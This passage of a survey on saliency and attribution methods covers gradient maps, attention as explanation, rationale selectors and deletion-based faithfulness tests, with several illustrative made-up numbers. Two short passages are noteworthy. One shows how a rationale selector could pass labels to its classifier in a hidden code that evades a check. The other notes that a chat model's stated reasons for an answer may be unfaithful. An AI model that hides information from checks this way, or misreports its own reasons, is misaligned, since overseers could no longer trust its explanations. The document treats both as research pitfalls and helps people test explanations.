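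Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, explained one sentiment prediction with seven methods. All seven marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive classification. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, chose gradient times input over a norm because a norm cannot show whether a word counts for or against a class.

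The program must also compute the gradient from either the class score or the probability. *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2021) counts six versions of the plain gradient when this choice is combined with the first three rules alone, and reports that nobody seemed to have measured the effect of using probabilities instead of scores. Two papers that both describe their method as "gradient" may therefore have produced their maps differently.

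Researchers also disagree about how much saturation matters in text. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) attributes noisy gradients in very deep language models to saturation and considers Integrated Gradients less vulnerable. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the ambiguity of language keeps large models from overfitting, which limits saturation. This reasoning suggests that saturation is less of a problem in these models but doesn't measure it.

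### Absent words and broken words

Text has no equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image classifiers. A vector of zeros is the simplest substitute, though it may not match any token's embedding. In many models, a token's vector also includes its position, so replacing it with zeros can erase the word's position as well as its identity. Integrated Gradients has a further difficulty because the model was never trained on the vectors between the baseline and the word's embedding.

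A real token, such as a padding or mask token, can also represent a missing word. Software adds padding tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and normally excludes these tokens from the model's computation. A padding token that is included in the computation and appears in the middle of a sentence is therefore an unfamiliar input. A mask token suits models trained to predict hidden words, because it appeared often in their training inputs.

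Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a mask token and measured the drop in probability. Their model, DeBERTa-v3, was trained partly to detect words that another network had swapped, so it may have had less exposure to mask tokens. Deleting the word avoids strange tokens but shifts the words after it and often breaks the grammar.

Many words consist of several tokens. If a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", a reader wants one colour for the whole word. Suppose the pieces score −0.30, +0.10 and −0.04, and the single token "dull" scores −0.20. Adding the pieces gives −0.24, which makes "unwatchable" more negative than "dull", while averaging them gives −0.08, which makes it less negative. Addition preserves completeness, but it suits signed scores better than vector lengths, which cannot cancel and so grow with the number of pieces. A program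 that deletes words should remove all the pieces together, because removing only "un" leaves the positive word "watchable".

### Why single words can mislead

Negation causes a problem that no choice of baseline solves. The made-up probabilities below show how deleting words could change the output of a sentiment classifier that correctly classifies "not bad at all".

| Words deleted | What remains | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
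|---|---|---|---|
| None | The acting was not bad at all | 0.90 | |
| not | The acting was bad at all | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| bad | The acting was not at all | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| at | The acting was not bad all | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| all | The acting was not bad at | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| not bad | The acting was at all | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| not bad at all | The acting was | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A map made by deleting single words would colour "bad" as strong evidence for a positive review. A developer might conclude that the classifier treats "bad" as praise, but the second row shows the opposite. Deleting "bad" lowers the probability only because the remaining "not at all" sounds negative. The four single-word drops also add up to 1.35, far more than the phrase's contribution of 0.35. Deleting the whole phrase correctly shows that "not bad at all" raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.90.

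Shapley values correct the total, but they can still give a word a misleading colour. If only "not" and "bad" can be removed, "not" gets 0.275 and "bad" gets 0.075, which add up to 0.35, so "bad" still looks like mild praise. Reporting three numbers is more informative. Adding only "not" to the rest of the sentence changes the probability by −0.20, adding only "bad" changes it by −0.40, and having both adds a further 0.95 to the sum of those changes. The SHAP variant SHAP-I reports such interactions, and *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes it in software for comparing text explanations.

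The drawback is that someone has to decide which phrases to test. A sentence of seven words has 28 unbroken spans, but a film review of 179 tokens, the average in the IMDb collection, has 16,110. A parser could reduce this number by proposing only grammatical phrases, though the map would then depend on the parser, much as an image map depends on its superpixels.

Dhaini and colleagues give the example of a review that their classifier got wrong, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". If the classifier ignored everything after "masterpiece", a faithful map would highlight only that word, even if the explanation looked unreasonable.

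### The dispute over attention

Attention seems to avoid these choices because it already gives every token one number. In the main models under dispute, a recurrent network called an LSTM processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. An attention layer gave the vectors weights that added up to one, and the classifier used the weighted sum. Researchers often coloured words by these weights and presented the result as the reason for the prediction.

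Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights can be read as explanations only if they broadly agree with other measures of importance and if different weights would lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on classification, question answering and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb reviews τ averaged 0.37, so about 68% of word pairs were in the same order. On posts about hockey and baseball it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Deleting words one at a time gave similarly weak agreement with attention.

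A simpler model that processed every word separately reached 0.65 on IMDb. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference comes from the LSTM, which mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. Because of this mixing, the weight on a word's vector can't be read as a weight on the word itself.

The second test changed only the attention weights of a trained model. In one negative film review, the original weights were mainly on "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that concentrated on "was" and produced the same 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across the collections, they could often find weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01.

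For example, suppose the LSTM has spread the effect of "waste" so widely that the vectors at "waste" and "was" would each give a class score of −4.6 on their own. Any weighted average of the two scores is also −4.6, a probability of 0.01, so the attention layer can put its weight on either word without changing the answer.

Hospital records that led the model to predict diabetes were an exception. For these, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive and no others could replace them.

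Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second test. A trained model's attention weights come from parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unreasonable to demand a unique explanation, since attention can provide one explanation among several.

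They proposed four tests of their own:

1. **Is attention needed?** They forced all the weights to be equal and retrained. On AG News, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Where attention does so little, the freedom to change it proves little about attention in general. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. **How much do weights vary anyway?** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied considerably, which makes the altered weights less remarkable.
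3. **Do the weights help another model?** They imposed fixed weights on a simple network that saw each word without its context.
4. **Can a whole model learn different weights?** They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible.

The third test gave these F1 scores:

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
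|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights evidently pick out words that are useful for the task, and the alternative weights mostly do not. But a word can be useful without the LSTM relying on it, so this is weaker support for faithfulness than it first appears.

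The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, a model with clearly different attention (a divergence of 0.405, where the maximum is about 0.69) classified as well as the original, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. Consistent training still allowed less freedom to change attention than adjusting it by hand for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that anyone looking to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious, a narrower claim on which the two papers nearly agree.

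### Where opinion stands

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that developers who looked at attention maps usually wanted to know which input tokens mattered most to a prediction. They saw no compelling reason to use attention for this, since saliency methods are designed for that purpose.

Later evidence mostly supports the case against using attention to explain classifications. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, describe experiments in which deleting the words with the most attention reversed fewer decisions than deleting those with the largest gradients, and models that put much of their attention on punctuation. Attention does better in tasks about grammar, where particular parts of a model consistently link verbs to their objects, but this describes the model's general behaviour, not one decision. The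 finding that different attention weights can produce the same prediction may not extend to every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train models with different attention for question answering and natural language inference.

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for the gradient and LIME maps of a model with a single attention layer and compared them with the attention weights. In such a model, a word's direct contribution is its attention weight times what its vector adds to the score. The main problem with attention maps is that they show only the weight. For example, if "popular" has a weight of 0.5 and a vector worth 0.1, while "questionable" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector worth −2, their contributions are 0.05 and −0.4. An attention map makes "popular" the brightest word, although the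 contribution of "questionable" is eight times as large and in the opposite direction. In Lopardo and colleagues' own example, attention maps also highlighted "popular" more than "questionable".

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient fixes this, because in a one-layer model the gradient is exactly how much the word's vector contributes to the output per unit of weight. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues include this product among their five methods. Transformers used in practice have many layers, so the product has the same problem as with the LSTM, which is that a word's vector also contains information from other words.

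Dangal and Shakya (2026) still call the question contested in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They increased language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in two models, seemed to get worse in a third, and showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a fourth. They infer that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. The models were small, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances, although some of the tests that showed no effect involved long ones.

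Recent work on single classifications tends to use raw attention as a comparison method or as one factor in a larger formula. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states the common position that attention patterns can be plausible without being faithful, and that only an intervention can establish a cause.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six explanation methods on five text models. Attention maps had the advantage of changing least when the input changed slightly, while LIME agreed best with the words that people had marked as reasons. Neither result shows that a map is faithful, meaning that it highlights the words the model relied on.

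### Selecting the evidence first

Another approach builds the explanation into the classifier. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trains two networks together. The first, the selector, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. The program then includes or drops each word at random according to its probability. The second network predicts the label from the included words alone.

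Nobody tells the selector which words are good reasons. Training instead minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of times the selection starts or stops)

The second term favours short rationales, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. The choice to include or drop a word has no gradient, so training needs a workaround. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a smooth approximation of the random choice when they trained such a model to produce cheap substitutes for human rationales.

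Jain and Wallace describe words selected in this way as "by construction responsible for model output". This is true of the second network, which receives only those words, but not of the two networks together, because the selector processes the whole text and its choice of words can encode information from the rest of it.

Suppose the selector recognises a negative review from the phrase "fall flat". It could select only "the" for negative reviews and only "a" for positive ones. Both words appear in almost every review, and the second network would soon learn the code. Predictions would be accurate, but the reader would learn nothing from the rationale. This code would even score better on the training objective than selecting "fall flat", because "the" is one word and "fall flat" is two. The selector could also use position, such as by selecting a word from the first half of positive reviews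 and the second half of negative ones. The choice of one word among 20 can encode more than four bits of information, and a positive or negative label needs only one bit.

A developer can check whether the selector is passing labels to its classifier in an obvious code by training a separate classifier on complete reviews and then giving it only the selected words. If the selector picks only "the" and the separate classifier cannot label the review from it, the choice of word probably encoded the label. This check could miss a subtler code. For example, the selector might choose a label based on a reviewer's name and then select a phrase that fits the label, such as "fall flat". The separate classifier would predict the same label from the phrase, even though the selector had relied on the name.

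Even a faithful rationale doesn't explain why the selector chose those words, since the selector is itself a neural network. The approach also requires training a new model, so it cannot explain a classifier already in use.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model has no fixed list of classes, so one way to make it classify text is to write the classes as sentences. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3 to score how strongly a medical abstract implied each of several descriptions, such as one for diseases of the digestive system. They used five descriptions per category and averaged the results. Because the description is part of the input, rewording it can change the saliency map even when the abstract stays the same.

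Chat models usually generate the class as a word. The prompt contains the review and an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative", and the class score is the score of that word as the next token. A saliency method attributes some of this score to the instruction, and a map of the review alone omits that part. To show why the model answered "negative" rather than "positive", the method can be applied to the difference between the two words' scores.

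LIME and SHAP work on these models without modification. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each abstract for each method, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation required limits SHAP on long texts. *NormXLogit* (2024) describes a score that takes much less computation, combining the length of a token's embedding with the class score computed from that token's final vector. Rare words tend to have longer embeddings and carry more information. However, a token's embedding has the same length in every sentence and for every class, so that part of the score cannot reflect the particular decision.

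Grad-ELLM, by Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapts the idea of Grad-CAM to models that generate text. At each layer, attention adds up vectors from the earlier tokens to help predict the next one. For token i, the method computes

attribution = ReLU( λᵢ × sum over channels c of w_c × vᵢ_c )

Here vᵢ is token i's value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the next word's score with respect to channel c of the attention output. The weight λᵢ measures how well the token matches the attention query, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Huang and Chan use it in place of the actual attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens. The program adds up the results over several layers.

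One example is a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". Other methods tended to highlight "positive" or words near it, while Grad-ELLM highlighted the whole phrase. A made-up case with two channels, one for praise and one for criticism, shows how this could happen. The gradients for the answer "negative" are −0.5 for the praise channel and 1 for the criticism channel.

| Token | λ | Praise | Criticism | Attribution |
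|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| little | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| positive, early layer | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 (from −0.5) |
| positive, later layer | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

In the early layer, "positive" counts against the answer, so the ReLU removes it. By the later layer, its vector includes information from "very little" and counts in favour of the answer. The highlight is reasonable for the phrase "very little positive", but part of the score on "positive" comes from the two words before it. Information in these models only flows forwards, so the last word of a phrase tends to carry the meaning of the whole phrase.

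Huang and Chan tested nine sets of word scores, including random ones, on a Llama and a Mistral model. When they blanked out high-scoring words and measured how much the output changed, Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, but its lead was small on one of them (0.520, against 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random scores). Random scores beat the plain gradient on that model. When they kept the high-scoring words instead, no method led consistently. They ran Integrated Gradients with 16 steps, fewer than its inventors usually needed, which may have lowered its results. Like other gradient methods, Grad-ELLM needs access to the model's internals.

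### Relevance through attention layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs new rules for transformers. In a ReLU network without biases, the values of gradient times input add up to the score. This fails for attention, which multiplies a weight by a vector when both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and an entry of the vector is 4, the output is 2. Gradient times input assigns 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the weight and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the entry, for a total of 4, twice the output.

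One remedy treats the weight as a constant and assigns all the relevance to the vector. Another splits the relevance equally between the two. The choice affects which words are highlighted, because only the second remedy accounts for how a word attracts attention to itself or to other words.

Normalisation layers rescale each token's vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, and gradient times input sums to zero. Treating the scaling factor as a constant keeps the relevance from vanishing.

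With such changes, the calculation still takes one backward pass, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes for a forecasting model. Sarpong and Commey value these methods because, unlike attention weights, they conserve relevance at each layer. However, the two remedies for attention can distribute the same total relevance differently among the words.

### When a model names its own reasons

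A user can also ask a chat model which words led to its answer. The reply may resemble a saliency map, but the model generates it like any other text, by predicting one token after another, without measuring how the score of its earlier answer depended on each word. The reply may list the words that people usually give as reasons, which would make it plausible whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a model classifies a review ending in "2/10" as negative with a probability of 0.97. When the user asks why, the model outputs "slow" and "dull" as its reasons. If deleting those two words lowers the probability only to 0.96, but deleting "2/10" lowers it to 0.60, the classification depended mainly on the rating. The model's stated reasons are a hypothesis that the user can test by deleting words.

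Asking for the reasons before the answer makes them part of the input the model uses to predict the label, so a saliency method can score them like any other words. But the label may still depend directly on "2/10", and the model may have generated the reasons to fit it.

Dhaini and colleagues use a language model in a more limited role. Their software computes scores with a method such as SHAP and gives them to the model, which only describes them in ordinary language. They don't ask the model to explain the classification itself, because its account could be unfaithful. The description can still misstate the scores, but a reader can compare the two.

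## Tests that delete the highlighted features

In the most common test of faithfulness, the tester removes the features that a saliency map ranks highest, runs the classifier again and measures how far its output falls. If those features mattered to the classifier, the fall should be large. Deleting "2/10" from a review to see whether a chat model relied on it is a small version of this test. Because nobody has to decide which features ought to matter, the test doesn't penalise a map for correctly showing that a classifier used the background, as comparison with human-drawn outlines does.

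### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE and, with it, the usual version of these tests for images. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the class against the share of the image removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

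The two tests can disagree. Take the classifier that outputs 1 if patch A or patch B is visible, and suppose that the other two patches, C and D, show only wall. Each patch fills a quarter of the image. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D.

| Test | Ranking | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
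| Deletion | A, C, B, D | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 |
| Insertion | A, B, C, D | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Insertion | A, C, B, D | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |

The first map gets the better deletion score because it ranks both pieces of evidence above the wall. The two maps get the same insertion score because patch A is enough by itself.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps of real photographs tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which helps explain why RISE does well on insertion. The paper favours deletion because deletion tests images close to the original, whereas insertion starts from a blank image far from it. This advantage holds only for the first part of the curve, because deletion also ends at a blank image.

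Most testers continue until they have changed every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets in which people have marked the words that justify each label. If p is the probability of the predicted class, then

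comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)
sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

In *Faithful to Whom?*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) describe a classifier that assigned the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 0.991 probability of being positive. They removed the words in the order that Integrated Gradients ranked them, either replacing each word with an "unknown word" token or closing the gap.

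| Words removed so far | Probability of "positive", gaps filled | Probability of "positive", gaps closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| beautiful | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| + images | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| + solemn | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| + The | 0.860 | 0.942 |
| + and | 0.948 | 0.946 |

If the map highlights the top three words, its comprehensiveness is 0.991 − 0.717 = 0.274 with the gaps filled, but only 0.111 with them closed. Removing two more words makes the classifier more confident again. The last row leaves only "words", the lowest-ranked word, so it also gives that word's sufficiency, 0.991 − 0.946 = 0.045, which is close to perfect. The classifier probably tends to predict "positive" when it has little input, so almost any part of this phrase would look sufficient.

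These tests also require choosing k, the number of highlighted words. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) warns that scores from datasets with different values of k are not comparable. A common remedy is to average the scores over several values of k.

### Missing evidence or a strange input

In a deletion test, the probability may fall merely because the altered input is unlike the classifier's training data. This is also the main weakness of methods that compute maps by hiding parts of an image.

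Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network could not use it.

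### Deleting, retraining and measuring again

Hooker and colleagues turned this experiment into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
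5. Repeat with shares from 10% to 90%, training five networks each time.

Deleting the pixels that a good map highlights should make accuracy fall quickly, because the new network would need them. For the best-known methods of the time, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, removing the chosen pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

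One objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies entirely on a hospital's marker, although the lungs also show the disease. A faithful map highlights the marker. ROAR removes the marker and trains a new network, which learns to use the lungs and is just as accurate. The map then scores poorly even though it correctly shows what the original classifier used.

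Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which four carried the signal, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Removing those 12 quickly damaged the original linear model but not the retrained ones, which they took as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model therefore did depend on the 12, although the data allowed a retrained model to manage without them.

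*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) makes a similar point with a two-pixel example in which the label depends only on pixel 1. A map that always highlights pixel 1, whatever the model does, gets the best possible ROAR result even though it carries no information about the model.

They also found that blurring a finished map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the classifier. Blurring also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant that fills the gaps by interpolating from neighbouring pixels. This seems to happen because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the object still shows when scattered pixels are removed, whereas removing a solid block removes all of it. On photographs of birds, removing a random 90% of pixels left a retrained network with 62% accuracy, and removing one random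 rectangle of the same area left it with 5%.

This casts doubt on the ranking from 2018. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of the difference may come from the shape of the highlights. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this by showing that smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR result to about that of Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth.

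### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, keep the original model and change the filler instead. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, takes the filler from an adversarial copy of the image, which is altered slightly to make the model fail. They build the copy in ten steps, each using the model's gradients to move the pixels in the direction that increases its error, within a fixed limit. They set the limit so that the complete copy reduces accuracy to about chance.

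To test a map, the program copies adversarial values into the top-ranked 5% of pixels, then 10%, and so on up to 50%, and records the classifier's accuracy each time. It does the same starting from the lowest-ranked pixels. A faithful map should produce a large gap between the two accuracy curves, because changing the pixels it ranks lowest should reduce accuracy only slightly.

The results for images depend a lot on the filler. Each number below is the average drop in accuracy when the program replaces the top-ranked pixels first, as a share of the drop from replacing all the pixels.

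| Pixels replaced first | Set to zero | Interpolated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM's top pixels | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Plain gradient's top pixels | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Random pixels | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

When the removed pixels were replaced with zeros, removing random pixels did as much damage as removing the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest. A tester who used only zeros would conclude that Grad-CAM's maps were worthless and the plain gradient's were better. With the other fillers, Grad-CAM did better than the plain gradient, and both did much better than random.

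Replacing pixels with zeros also gave contradictory rankings of the explanation methods. In six of nine combinations of image dataset and model, methods that did well when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first tended to do badly when the lowest-ranked were removed first. With adversarial values, the two rankings agreed to some extent in all nine. Across images, audio and recordings of brain activity, AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings. It led in five of the nine image settings, but interpolation did better on all three ImageNet models.

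Hsieh and colleagues also argue that AIM is less biased, because a random map produces almost no gap between its two curves. For images, though, the gap was about as small when the filler was zeros (−0.001) as when it was AIM (0.000), compared with 0.022 for interpolation. The check is also weak in principle, because the top 20% and bottom 20% of a random ranking are both random sets of pixels, so the expected gap is zero with any filler, however misleading.

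AIM's adversarial changes leave the dog's face in the picture, so the test shows where tampering makes the classifier fail, which may not be the part of the image it relies on. Adversarial images are also unlike the training data. Hsieh and colleagues haven't tested the method on transformers or language models.

### Comparing highlighted words with random ones

For text, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) accounts for the strange inputs that deletion creates by comparing the highlighted tokens with random ones. It keeps the 20% of tokens that a map ranks highest, removes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains. It then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. Since the random sets produce equally broken text, the damage from broken text should roughly cancel out.

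In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left the probability is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The share of the prediction that survives is

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. Subtracting the output for empty text also addresses the problem in Crothers and colleagues' example, where a leftover word looked sufficient because the classifier was already biased towards "positive".

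Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on attention and gradient maps for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tried both deleting tokens and replacing them with text from other examples, and some results differed greatly between the two methods. For Llama 3.2 on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention maps was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The maps would therefore count as clearly faithful under deletion but worse than random under replacement.

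That case is an outlier. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median difference for attention maps was 1.7 points. For the long film reviews in IMDb, replacement usually gave the higher score instead. Llama 3.2 scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Deleting four-fifths of a long review may damage it so badly that the remaining words hardly matter. Replacement is also flawed, because the borrowed text can carry an opinion that competes with the highlighted words. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting a map more when the two agree, as with another model, Qwen, on the inference task (77.3% and 77.5%).

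When the program deleted tokens, saliency maps did worse than random choices in 18 of 56 combinations of English dataset, model and method. Gradient maps accounted for 14 of these. In several film reviews, the gradient ranked the word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous", and keeping "a" preserved less of the prediction than any random choice did.

The count of 18 probably overstates the problem. Half of those win rates lie between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for comparable results extend about five points either way. Their formula also counts ties as losses. In a text of five tokens, the top 20% is a single token, and a random draw ties by picking the same one a fifth of the time, so even a random map would win only about 40% of its comparisons. The lowest score, 29.5% for GPT-2's gradient maps on the inference task, is harder to explain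 in these ways, but in a separate test of the prompt, the win rate for these maps ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on how the question was worded.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with how well the highlighted words matched the words people had marked as reasons. For three models on the inference task, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. Noise in both measures could hide a weak relationship, and the comparison used only one dataset. If the result holds more widely, choosing the explanation that looks most sensible would not help select a faithful one, at least as measured by this test.

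### What a deletion score can establish

A deletion test can support the claim that, for one model and one input, changing the highlighted features in a particular way affects the output more than changing others would. The claim is stronger if deleting the highlighted features has more effect than deleting random ones of the same number and shape, and if the result holds with several replacements for the deleted features. Most of these tests use only the order of the attributions, so they don't show whether the sizes are right. They also don't show how the features affect each other. In the review that calls a film "not bad at all", deleting "bad" lowers the probability of "positive", so a map that marks "bad" as praise passes the test.

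A low score is harder to interpret, because the map may be wrong, the classifier may have other evidence for the same answer, or its answer may hardly ever change. Crothers and colleagues compared two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that detect toxic comments about equally well. They replaced words in order of importance until the answer changed. RoBERTa's answer never changed for 86% of comments, compared with 9% for BERT, so its explanations looked much less faithful. But about 91% of the comments in that collection were inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment should not make it toxic, so RoBERTa scored worse for keeping answers that should not have changed. Deletion scores can therefore be used to compare explanations of the same model, but they are a poor way to decide which of two models is easier to explain.

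Rankings of saliency methods are unreliable even for a single model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers calculated the same measures in different ways, which significantly affected the scores. It also applied reliability checks from psychological testing and found that the measures could be inconsistent from one saliency map to another. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) compared methods across several measures and concluded that each measure has hidden assumptions and that existing evaluations don't provide a fair or meaningful comparison.

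A good score can also come from changing the classifier rather than the map. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds insertion and deletion scores to the training objective. A classifier trained this way may be easier to explain, or it may only have learned to respond to partly erased images in ways that improve its scores.

These weaknesses matter when the scores inform a decision about people. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used deletion and insertion areas to test whether Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ explain skin diagnoses equally well for patients with different skin tones. A classifier built on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, showed a significant gap, but the group with the better explanations depended on whether the measure was deletion or insertion.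 PanDerm, a model made for dermatology, showed no significant gap, and its accuracy also differed less between skin tones.

A difference in confidence alone could produce that reversal. For example, the classifier might start at a probability of 0.9 for one group and 0.6 for the other, with equally good maps and so curves of the same shape.

| | Starts at 0.9 | Starts at 0.6 | Group that seems to have better maps |
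|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.27 | 0.18 | Starts at 0.6 |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.63 | 0.42 | Starts at 0.9 |

Dividing each area by the starting probability gives 0.3 for deletion and 0.7 for insertion in both groups, and the apparent unfairness disappears. The filler could also affect the results, since a black or grey patch stands out more against some skin tones than others. An audit that used raw areas and a single filler could therefore report a bias in the explanations that was actually caused by the test.

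## Tests where the right answer is known

Deletion scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what score a correct map would get. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up cases where they know something that a faithful map must show. For example, the maps should change if researchers badly damage the classifier, and if they plant a word that decides the label, the maps should highlight it.

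### Wrecking the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew its saliency maps again. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should look quite different afterwards. They tested Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). In the main version of the test, they randomised the top layer, which produces the class scores, and then worked down towards the pixels, redrawing the maps at each stage (17 stages for Inception v3). In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest.

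They compared the maps from before and after in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one keeping the signs of the attributions and the other ignoring them. The third, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the fourth compares the directions of edges.

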